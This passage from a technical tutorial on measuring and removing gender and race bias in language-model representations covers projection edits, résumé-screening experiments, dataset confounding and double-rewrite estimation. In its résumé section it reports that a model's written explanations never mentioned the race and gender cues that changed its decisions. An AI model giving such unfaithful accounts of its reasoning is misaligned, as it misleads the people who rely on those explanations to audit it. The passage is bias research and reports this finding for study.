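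### Four measures for each pair

As before, x is the text about a woman, x′ is its counterpart about a man, and h(x) and h(x′) are their embeddings. The system gives x the score s(x). We write s₀(x) for its score in the second run, after we set the projections of both texts to the same neutral value.

Suppose a scorer multiplies the coordinates for gender, occupation and style by the weights (0.1, 0.5, 0) and adds the results. The formal text about the female nurse, at (1, 1, 3), scores 0.6, and its counterpart, at (−1, 1, 3), scores 0.4. Setting the gender coordinate to zero moves both texts to (0, 1, 3), where both score 0.5.

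| Measure | Formula | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Paired shift | u·(h(x) − h(x′)) | 2 |
| Share of the embedding change that lies along u | (u·(h(x) − h(x′)))² / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² | 100% |
| Output gap | s(x) − s(x′) | 0.2 |
| Part of the gap that disappears | (s(x) − s(x′)) − (s₀(x) − s₀(x′)) | 0.2 |

The share measures how much the direction accounts for the difference between the two embeddings. If the rewrite had also made the woman's version more formal by 1, the share would fall to 80%. A scorer with a weight of 0.05 on style would then produce a gap of 0.25, and 0.05 of it would remain after we held the gender coordinate fixed. A remaining gap comes either from an off-target change in the pair or from a part of the attribute that the direction doesn't capture.

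*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) estimated gender directions in real models from nine word pairs such as she/he, averaging each word's embedding over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. The direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the squared differences within the pairs, depending on the model, compared with 18% when the same procedure was applied to random word pairs. Gender therefore stands out clearly, but more than half of the squared difference within the gender pairs lies in other directions, and outputs can respond to that part too.

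If a scorer computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, removing u reduces the gap by the scorer's weight along u times the paired shift, here 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In a search engine that ranks by dot product, the query embedding serves as the weights.

Fixing the projection at one value can also create a gap between scores. In the two-number example from the start, the doctor sentences were at (7, 1) and (7, 2), u was (0.6, 0.8), and a query at (1, 0) gave both sentences a score of 7. Setting both projections to zero moves the sentences to (4, −3) and (3.52, −2.64), so their scores become 4 and 3.52. The direction covered only 64% of the difference between the sentences, and removing it made their equal scores unequal. It is therefore best to report the gap before and after the edit as well as the percentage removed.

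### Averages over many pairs

With n pairs, there are two obvious ways to average the output gaps:

$$\text{signed: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i)-s(x_i')\big) \qquad\qquad \text{absolute: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|s(x_i)-s(x_i')\big|$$

The signed average shows whether the system favours one group overall, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a system adds 0.2 to women's scores for nursing jobs and subtracts 0.2 from their scores for engineering jobs, its signed average is zero when there are equal numbers of both jobs. Its average absolute gap is 0.2. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses absolute values for this reason.

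In practice, opposite effects can cancel almost completely in an average. An and colleagues took biographies without names or gendered pronouns, inserted each of 470 first names, and asked the model for the person's occupation, using about 3.6 million prompts per model. For each of 28 occupations, they correlated how female a name is with how often the model got the occupation right. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations ranged from 0.68 for dietitians to −0.55 for pastors, where a positive value means the model was right more often with female names. The 28 correlations average 0.02, but their absolute values average 0.29.

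Absolute averages have the opposite weakness, because noise never cancels. If gender has no effect but the gaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the absolute average will still be about 0.04. The same measurement on pairs that differ only in a harmless rewording gives a baseline.

Neither average distinguishes a system that changes every score by 0.02 from one that changes one score in ten by 0.2, though the second is more likely to keep someone from getting a job. A histogram of the gaps, or a few percentiles, shows the difference. It also helps to read the pairs with the largest gaps, because some of them will be bad pairs.

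For yes-or-no decisions, the distribution reduces to a few counts. Suppose a system accepts 80 of 1,000 résumés only under the first name and 20 only under the second, and makes the same decision under both names for the other 900. The acceptance rates differ by 6 percentage points, but the name changed the decision for 10% of the résumés. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether chance could plausibly explain the difference between 80 and 20, and the other 900 résumés don't affect the result.

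Attributes with more than two groups need a measure of spread. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, made four versions of each applicant profile, with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. They took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged it over profiles and multiplied it by 100. The result is 0 if all four versions always get the same decision, and 50 if two are always accepted and two rejected.

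A score of 0 can also mean that the system has stopped working. When Nguyen and Tan added a sentence to the prompt saying that they did not support affirmative action, a small Gemma model rejected every applicant, and its bias score fell from 13.54 to 0. Any measure of the gap should therefore be reported with the average score or acceptance rate.

### Zeroing, moving to the midpoint, and swapping

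There are three common ways to change the projection while leaving the rest of the embedding alone. Zeroing subtracts the projection:

$$h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

Midpoint editing moves every text to the value b, halfway between the average projections of the two groups:

$$h - (u\cdot h - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u\cdot\mu_1 + u\cdot\mu_0\big)$$

Swapping gives one member of a pair the projection of the other:

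$$h(x) - \big(u\cdot h(x)\big)\,u + \big(u\cdot h(x')\big)\,u$$

In the nurse example, zero is the midpoint, so zeroing the gender coordinate is the same as setting it to the midpoint. This is rarely true of real embeddings. Suppose every gender coordinate were larger by 10, so that the texts are at (11, 1, 3) and (9, 1, 3) and score 1.6 and 1.4. A system that accepts scores above 1 accepts both. Midpoint editing gives both texts a score of 1.5, and the system still accepts them. Zeroing gives both a score of 0.5, and the system now rejects them.

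Swapping is the more demanding test because giving the woman's text the man's projection should produce the man's score, 1.4, and damage to the model is unlikely to produce exactly that number. But a successful swap doesn't show that the direction holds only the attribute. Swapping the entire embedding would always succeed, and a direction that also captures other differences between the groups can pass too.

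Activation steering adds the same vector to every embedding. Both members of a pair move by the same amount, so the paired shift doesn't change, and a scorer that only adds up weighted coordinates would show the same gap as before. Any change in the gap comes from non-linear steps later in the network. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tests steering on a model that reads tables of medical and criminal records instead of text, with race as the attribute. It tests four learned steering vectors on two datasets each. At the chosen strength, steering reduced the average absolute gap in seven of the eight cases and raised it by 0.165 in the other.

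Edits can also change outputs that have nothing to do with the attribute. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) measured this for several kinds of edit, including one that shifts hidden states from one gender to the other. A language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an edit. To control for this, the researchers worked out which random draws could have produced a given sentence and reused them in the edited model. On 500 sentences that began with the first words of a Wikipedia sentence, even the most precise edits, which targeted a single fact such as the location of the Louvre, changed 10% to 15% of the text. The gender edit also altered unrelated sentences.

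Part of a change in the output gap may be a side effect of disturbing the network. Two controls help detect this. One is to make an edit of the same size along a random direction, and the other is to edit texts that don't mention the attribute, whose scores should stay the same.

Where we make the edit also matters. With a dedicated embedding model, we edit the final vector once, and the only later step is comparing it with a query. In a generative model, every token has its own hidden state, so an edit has to cover all of them. Later layers may also reconstruct the attribute from information the edit left in other directions.

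### Swapping gender in GPT-J

Fabien Roger, then at the organisation SaferAI, described early swapping experiments in a post on the forum LessWrong. He used GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One pair was "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Roger ran the model on both, replaced the projection of the "his" sentence with that of the "her" sentence after a chosen layer, and recorded the probability of "pink" as the next word. The success rate is:

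$$\text{success} = \frac{\log p_{\text{swap}} - \log p_{\text{his}}}{\log p_{\text{her}} - \log p_{\text{his}}}$$

If "pink" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "his" and 1 in 100 after "her", a swap that raises it to 1 in 1,000 has a success rate of 50%. Roger clipped the rate to between 0 and 1. Clipping keeps a pair with a tiny original gap from dominating the average, but it hides swaps that overshoot or push the probability the wrong way.

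For the second kind of test, he removed the direction by moving all projections to their median, and measured how much of the gap disappeared:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gap after the edit}}{\text{gap before the edit}}$$

Roger estimated the directions from simple sentences, such as "She took", where the model should continue with "her". A probe's weights did almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". R-LACE, the erasure method that searches for the best direction to remove, worked much better. It also worked on the colour sentences and, to some extent, in French. In the comments, Roger adds that the difference in means works nearly as well as R-LACE and takes far less compute. The gap between the probe's weights and the difference in means is another example of the difference between a filter and a pattern.

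His own method, Causal Direction Extraction, searches directly for the direction that makes swaps succeed, without using the labels. It uses gradient descent to minimise the difference between the model's predictions after the swap and its predictions for the sentence that supplied the projection. It did slightly better than R-LACE, which isn't surprising, since it was trained on the same kind of test used to evaluate it.

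Roger names three limits of the swap test. If the two sentences differ in something besides gender, a good direction can get a low score. The test also doesn't penalize a direction for capturing information besides gender, so he ran swaps on unrelated sentences about politics and facts as a control. Finally, success on a few sentence patterns doesn't guarantee success on others, and he had written only 5 patterns for training and 11 for testing.

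The third limit turned out to matter. Roger later added a note that he had become less excited about the method after two more experiments. In one, he automatically swapped the pronouns and names in ordinary web text. His method worked much less well on this text, while removing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. In the other, removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on gender bias benchmarks. The note gives no figures and doesn't name the benchmarks, so it can serve only as a warning, but it carries some weight because Roger was reporting against his own method.

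### Race and gender directions in résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with hiring decisions. They took the directions from short scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study by Anthropic, about decisions such as hiring and lending. Names, pronouns or explicit statements in these texts signal a person's race and gender. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation σ:

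$$\tilde u = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma + 0.0001}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde u}{\lVert \tilde u \rVert}$$

LDA would divide by σ² if the coordinates were uncorrelated, so this direction lies between the difference in means and a filter. They then applied midpoint editing along the race and gender directions, at every token and in every layer. This was enough to change decisions, although such an edit generally doesn't make the group means equal, so a linear probe could still detect some trace of race afterwards.

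Karvonen and Marks took real résumés of IT workers, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. With otherwise plain prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

The gap grew when the prompts included a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page. Adding details about Meta raised it from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points. The models always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. All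 of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes may not hold for current ones, but testing with a plain template can still miss a gap that appears in realistic prompts.

The gap didn't show in the models' written reasoning either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or gender in its explanations. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" for transferable skills but rejected "Todd Baker", with an otherwise identical résumé, for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

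Midpoint editing reduced the gaps in the open models to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on résumés without names, to which Karvonen and Marks added a line about an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse, and an edit along directions from the synthetic scenarios removed most of that preference. The preference alone wouldn't show that the models were responding to race, because a college also signals prestige and region. The edit's success is better evidence that they were, because its directions came from separate texts about race.

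The side effects varied between models. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the share of candidates accepted in realistic prompts, both as percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
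| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Correcting bias can't fully explain why the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to that correction. Raising one group's rate to match the other's changes the average by only half the gap, so closing even a 15-point gap would add at most 7.5 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient towards everyone, and an employer would notice that before the smaller gap.

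Zeroing was worse. It worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, possibly because their hidden states are exceptionally large.

Readers commenting on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a LessWrong post about the paper, raised two further weaknesses, and the post's author accepted both. The realistic prompts contained a lot about the company but very little about the job, although real advertisements mostly describe the job. The paper also lacked a comparison with fine-tuning, so we don't know whether ordinary training would have closed the gaps as well. The post's author added that the models showed no bias on the scenarios used to estimate the directions, so a useful direction can be estimated from texts on which the model is unbiased.

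### Why removing the direction worked in one case and not the other

The two tests probably measured different things. Karvonen and Marks compared résumés that differ only in name and pronouns, and their direction captures what changes with those signals. Many bias benchmarks measure stereotypes, such as whether a model associates nurses with women. Gonen and Goldberg showed that such associations can remain in word embeddings after a gender direction is removed. An edit can therefore close the gap between Sarah's and David's résumés while leaving the stereotype about nurses largely intact. This explanation is only a guess because Roger doesn't name his benchmarks.

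Roger also edited one layer at a time, so later layers could rebuild gender from other directions, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer. He derived his directions from a handful of sentence patterns, while they used over a hundred scenario templates, each about a paragraph long. Their models were larger than GPT-J and, unlike GPT-J, were trained to follow instructions. Nobody has run both tests with the same model and direction, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

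Nguyen and Tan's experiments fall between the two. They also studied decisions about applicants whose names signal race, but they trained a whole subspace so that swapping two applicants' values in it would affect the decision in the same way as swapping their names. Gemma's subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. In the two models they tested, swapping these values produced the intended decision 74% to 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values with the average over all applicants reduced Gemma's bias score by 37% to 57%.

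That improvement was smaller and more fragile than the one Karvonen and Marks achieved. Changing the prompt format or stating the applicant's race outright could make the edit fail. A subspace that covers a quarter of the model's dimensions and is trained on one prompt format can pick up far more features of that format than the difference between two averages can. This is probably why the simpler method generalized better, though Nguyen and Tan also used much smaller models.

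The effect of removing a direction has to be measured on the outputs that matter, because earlier research doesn't show a consistent link between bias inside a model and bias in its outputs. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the findings as mixed. In early studies, reducing bias in word embeddings had weak or inconsistent effects on tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Later studies found negligible links between internal and output bias after fine-tuning, but stronger ones when people adapt a model through prompts.

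### When projections and outputs disagree

It would save work if we could predict output gaps from projections alone. An and colleagues tested this with their 470 names. For each occupation, they correlated a name's projection on the gender direction with the probability that the model gave to the correct occupation, and compared the result with the output correlations described above. These are some of the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

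| Occupation | Output: female names and correct answers | Internal: projection and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two columns had a rank correlation of 0.61, and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. Projections therefore give a rough idea of where to look for bias. But they largely missed the strong bias for nurses and journalists, and they suggested a bias against female professors and accountants that barely appeared in the answers. An and colleagues conclude that detecting bias this way remains unreliable. They also didn't edit the projections, so even a close match would not have shown that the gender direction caused the answers. Names that differ in projection can also differ in popularity and ethnicity, which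 might affect the answers instead.

A small shift between paired sentences can also be misleading. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and estimated a gender direction with a linear classifier that distinguished female from male words with 92% accuracy. They then took short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), projected the job title's embedding onto this direction, and checked whether the sign of the projection matched the subject's gender.

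The sign was right for 82.5% of sentences that fit a stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against one. Dutch has female forms for some job titles, such as "directrice" for a female director, while the ordinary form can refer to anyone. For sentences about a woman in a typically male job, the sign was right only 9% of the time with the ordinary form and 83% of the time with the female form. The model seems to have relied much more on the ending of the job title than on the subject of the sentence.

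Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit cues often fail to override what the model has learned. Their measure doesn't quite support this, because it records only which side of zero a word falls on. Changing "man" to "vrouw" (woman) might move "loodgieter" (plumber) a long way towards female without crossing zero, and zero need not be neutral. The paired shift would settle this, because it measures how far the word moves. They also measured only embeddings, in a model trained on far less text than usual, so the effect on any real system is unknown.

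A shift close to zero would not be a sign of fairness. A translation system with the same tendency could translate the plumber as a man in both sentences. The two outputs would then be identical and the output gap zero, although one translation would be wrong. When the correct output depends on the attribute, we have to compare each output with the correct answer as well as with its counterpart.

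## Separating the model's bias from the dataset's

These measurements depend on the texts as well as the model. If the texts about women and the texts about men differ in some other way, such as the jobs they describe, that difference can affect the attribute direction, the output gap, or both. This dataset-level bias can make a fair model appear biased or hide a real bias in the model.

### How the mix of texts tilts the direction

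Take 100 texts in the three-coordinate space of gender, occupation and style:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 40 | 10 |
| Engineers | 10 | 40 |

These are the proportions from the earlier example of leakage within a profession, so the difference in means is again (2, 1.2, 0). It points about 31 degrees away from the true gender direction, (1, 0, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0.86, 0.51, 0).

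The sentence "The nurse finished the report" doesn't mention gender, so its embedding is (0, 1, 0). Its projection onto u is 0.51, and the same sentence about an engineer gets −0.51. Both sentences have a gender coordinate of exactly zero, so the association between nurses and women comes entirely from the 100 texts, not from the model.

Paired shifts are much less distorted. A pair that differs by (2, 0, 0) shifts by 1.71 along u instead of 2, and this shift is the same for every occupation because occupation cancels within the pair.

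Removing the tilted direction u from the embeddings does more damage than measuring along it. The scorer from the last section, with weights (0.1, 0.5, 0), gave the woman's nursing text 0.2 more than the man's. After we set both projections onto u to zero, the gap is about −0.39, so the man's text now scores higher, by nearly twice the original gap. This happens because u includes a good deal of "nurse", and the woman's text has the larger projection onto u, so it loses more of its "nurse" component. With weights (0, 0.5, 0), which give gender no weight, the gap goes from zero to −0.44.

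Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe this failure for a probe's weights, also using gender and profession as the example. They prove that a probe can use profession even when gender features alone would classify every text correctly. The proof covers probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest texts. If profession also sorts those texts correctly, the probe gives it some weight because doing so increases that distance.

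They then trained each classifier only on texts with a single value of the unwanted concept, so that it could not be using that concept. Removing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged. But the accuracy of a classifier for contradictions between sentences fell to chance when they ran INLP on data where the concept and the task were correlated. Two classifiers for tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts to remove, fell below 60% accuracy. The contradiction classifier did not collapse when the correlation was absent.

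### Balancing, reweighting and whitening

The 100 texts already include 50 women and 50 men, so equal group sizes don't help. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise reports that probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside the concept.

The mix of occupations has to be the same for each gender. Keeping 10 texts from each cell of the table gives a difference in means of (2, 0, 0) but discards 60 texts. Reweighting gives the same difference without discarding any, by counting each female engineer and each male nurse four times. If all four cells are equally noisy, the reweighted average for each gender is as precise as one from 32 texts, compared with 20 when texts are discarded. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) weights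 groups equally in this way when it tests whether a direction belongs to the unwanted concept or to the main task.

A third option is to estimate the direction from examples of nurses alone. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends using examples from only one class, because otherwise the estimate mixes the unwanted feature with the real one. The resulting direction is safe to use for nurses but may not be accurate for engineers.

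All three remedies need labels for the confounding property. If a dataset is balanced by occupation but has no labels for seniority or writing style, differences in those properties remain in the direction. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because they balance every property the rewrite doesn't change, including those nobody labeled.

Whitening, the step in LEACE that adjusts for correlated coordinates, helps with reading the attribute but not with erasing it. If we multiply the difference in means by the inverse covariance of the 100 embeddings, we get (2, 0, 0), and the genderless nurse now scores zero. This works perfectly only because one coordinate in the example holds nothing but gender. LEACE uses (2, 0, 0) to set how far it moves each embedding, but it still moves the embedding along (2, 1.2, 0). The table shows how this affects the nurse pair's scores when the scorer stays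 fixed.

| Edit | Woman's text | Man's text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Zero the difference in means | 0.13 | 0.52 | −0.39 |
| LEACE | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| SPLICE | 0.35 | 1.40 | −1.05 |
| Zero the direction from balanced texts or pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The three edits in the middle make the average embedding the same for women and men across the 100 texts. Most of the women are nurses, so this requires making the embedding of a woman's nursing text less nurse-like than that of a man's. SPLICE, the extension of LEACE called SPLINCE earlier, must also preserve the overall link between embeddings and occupation. In this example it does so by exaggerating the occupation of male nurses and female engineers.

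SPLICE has an advantage at the different task it was designed for, which is removing one concept while preserving another that is correlated with it. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to remove gender stereotypes about jobs from Llama models while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Because the two are correlated, removing the stereotypes also removes some of the factual signal. In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise on a scale of factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. Removing the directions that covary with stereotypes lowered this factor to 5.9, and LEACE lowered it to 12.1. SPLICE raised it to 24.3, overshooting the original. In Llama 3 8B, all three methods weakened the factual signal, SPLICE the least.

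Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between these edits does not matter if someone then retrains a linear scorer without a penalty on its weights. The differences in the table therefore apply to systems that keep their old scorer, as most uses of a language model do.

### How the mix of texts distorts the score

The simplest bias measurement skips directions and pairs, and compares the average score of texts about women, F, with that of texts about men, M:

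$$\text{naive} = \frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{x \in F} s(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{x \in M} s(x)$$

On the 100 texts, the scorer with weights (0.1, 0.5, 0) gives texts about women an average score of 0.4 and texts about men an average of −0.4. The naive gap is therefore 0.8, four times the gap of 0.2 within a pair. The scorer that ignores gender still has a naive gap of 0.6, which comes entirely from the occupations.

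A real bias can disappear in the same way. With weights (−0.3, 0.5, 0), every woman scores 0.6 less than a man with the same job and style. But women in the dataset are more often nurses, and this scorer gives nurses higher scores, so the two effects cancel and the naive gap is exactly zero. Collecting more texts in the same proportions would reduce the noise in these estimates but not correct them.

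### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Counterfactual pairs solve this problem if the rewrites are good. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for flawed rewrites. The paper studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges during training, but the method works for any score.

Write m(x) for text x rewritten to be about a man, and f(x) for x rewritten to be about a woman. The single-rewrite comparison sets each original against its rewrite:

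$$x \in F:\; s(x) - s(m(x)) \qquad\qquad x \in M:\; s(f(x)) - s(x)$$

The double-rewrite comparison rewrites the rewrite back again and never uses the original's score:

$$x \in F:\; s(f(m(x))) - s(m(x)) \qquad\qquad x \in M:\; s(f(x)) - s(m(f(x)))$$

RATE averages these differences over all the texts. Both texts in each pair have now been through the rewriter, so any change it makes to every text, such as correcting the spelling, affects both scores and cancels out in the difference.

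To check the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used an attribute that should not matter, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, fixed typos without being asked. One review went through these stages:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
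| Rewritten once: "Great to see some of…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice: "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if vowels lowered the reward model's score. The double-rewrite comparison gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

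Starting from both groups, as suggested in the section on writing pairs, would not have been enough here because rewriting affected the two sets of originals differently. If the true effect is a, and fixing typos adds 2 points to one group's texts and nothing to the other's, the two results are a − 2 and a, which average to a − 1 instead of a.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be about zero. They resampled film reviews in steps, raising the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among the positive ones and lowering it from 50% to 0% among the negative ones. The naive estimate closely tracked the resampling. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

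On real reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Some of the length bias that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from the evaluation data. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so expense is not a good reason to skip the second rewrite.

### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE's estimate is correct on average and gets closer to the true value as the sample grows. They present these assumptions as sufficient, so the method may also work without them.

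1. **Same errors in both directions.** The rewriter's off-target changes come from the same distribution whether it is making a text about a woman or about a man.
2. **Additivity.** The score is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and the other depends on what the rewriter may alter, such as spelling.

The first assumption is doubtful for gender. In the earlier case, the rewriter makes texts warmer only when it rewrites them to be about women. Suppose this warmth raises the score by w points. For an original about a woman, the single-rewrite comparison correctly gives a. The double-rewrite comparison gives a + w because only the final version has the added warmth, so rewriting twice makes this error worse.

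Three checks help, though none is conclusive:

- **Compare the originals with their twice-rewritten versions.** These have the same attribute, so their average scores should match. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift in one dataset, which rules out the single-rewrite comparison there. The check doesn't reveal whether the errors depend on the direction.
- **Measure other properties inside the twice-rewritten pairs.** Length, reading level, spelling errors and a rating of warmth should have the same average in f(m(x)) and m(x). This is the check that can expose the warm rewriter, but only for properties that someone measures.
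- **Rewrite a third time.** The texts m(x) and m(f(m(x))) both end with the same instruction, so their scores should agree on average. If they don't, the changes accumulate with each rewrite. A rewriter that adds warmth to every text about a woman and removes it again can still pass.

A rewriter also needs a text that already has the attribute to be changed. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A text that doesn't mention gender presents the same problem, because the rewriter has to add a mention of it.

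Work on non-native English provides evidence against additivity. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, added typical learners' mistakes to three bias benchmarks. In one, WinoBias, a model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. The bias score is its accuracy when the answer fits a gender stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. The researchers added identical mistakes to both sentences in a pair, so the mistakes alone could not favour either one.

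The bias score still rose when 30% of the words had mistakes, from 29.2 to 34.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.7 to 12.2 in Qwen2.5-32B. Mistakes in 5% of the words had little effect. Real learners' texts usually have mistakes in 10% to 20% of the words, and at those rates the increases were smaller than at 30% but often significant.

The effect of gender in these models thus depends on the quality of the writing, so the two effects are not additive. If the rewriter corrects spelling and grammar, we measure the bias on clean text, which may be lower than the bias that applicants with imperfect English face. To measure the bias they face, we can put the same mistakes into both members of each pair after rewriting.

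### Rewriting twice to estimate a direction

The same idea applies to projections if we replace the score s(x) with u·h(x). If we are still estimating the direction, we replace s(x) with the whole embedding h(x) instead. Reber and colleagues tested only scores, so this extends their method.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the original texts about women are casual, with style −3, and those about men are formal, with style 3. The rewriter swaps the gender and makes every text formal. For a female nurse, the original is (1, 1, −3) and the rewrite is (−1, 1, 3), so subtracting the male version from the female version gives (2, 0, −6). For a male nurse, the same subtraction gives (2, 0, 0). The average is (2, 0, −3), which is about 56 degrees from the gender direction. If each rewrite is then rewritten back to the original gender, the difference between the two rewrites is (2, 0, 0)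 for both nurses, because both rewrites are formal.

The example easily satisfies additivity because it keeps gender and style in separate coordinates. In a real model, the shift from "he" to "she" might be smaller in sloppy text than in formal text. To check, we can sort the pairs by writing quality and compare their paired shifts. It also makes sense to compute the angle between a direction and its double-rewrite version before replacing one with the other. If the angle is only a few degrees, the rewriter's side effects barely change the direction, and the second rewrite isn't needed to find it.

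### Why the effect can depend on the starting group

Texts about women and texts about men describe different situations, so changing the gender can have a different effect on each set. Take the system from the last section that adds 0.2 to women's scores for nursing jobs and subtracts 0.2 from their scores for engineering jobs. Among the 100 texts, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The average effect of being a woman instead of a man is then:

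- for the texts about women: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12
- for the texts about men: 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12

Statisticians call these the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated. Both are correct, and their average over the whole collection is zero. Reber and colleagues report the two separately and find that they can differ substantially in real reward models.

This changes how to interpret an earlier calculation. Suppose pairs that start from women give a gap of 0.5 and pairs that start from men give 0.9. The true effect might be 0.7 in both groups, with rewriting causing the difference, or it might really be 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Single rewrites aren't enough to tell which. If double rewrites give about 0.7 for both groups, rewriting caused the difference. If they still give 0.5 and 0.9, the groups probably do differ.

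Even when good pairs remove confounding, the average effect depends on which situations the pairs cover. A collection with 70 nurses and 30 engineers would give this system an average effect of 0.08 instead of zero, although every pair is perfect and the system hasn't changed. The right number to report therefore depends on the question. Measuring what the women in a particular applicant pool gain or lose requires the effect on texts about women from that pool. Comparing two systems requires the same mix of jobs for both, or a separate result for each job.

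### How much the wording matters

Test designers also choose the wording, which early work found could determine the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates from published bias tests and changed their tense, voice or punctuation, or replaced words with synonyms, without changing their meaning. All the tests used versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

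In one test, the model filled in a blank, and the score was the percentage of positive traits it associated more with men. The score was 22% for the template "[person] is [trait]", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% when "can be described as" replaced it. In another test, the model judged whether one sentence followed from a second, and changing the template from active to passive changed the gender gap from −0.114 to 0.175.

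For sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different verdict from the original. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because nine of the 13 only went from significant to not significant, which can happen when an effect is close to the threshold. One template reversed the direction of the bias.

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that such changes can also change how models rank on measured bias. They added harmless details to test sentences, for example changing "the engineer informed the client" to "the engineer, who just returned from the beach, informed the client". In another test, they made the verbs negative, and one older model's measured bias dropped from 41.64 to 13.40, which changed its rank relative to RoBERTa.

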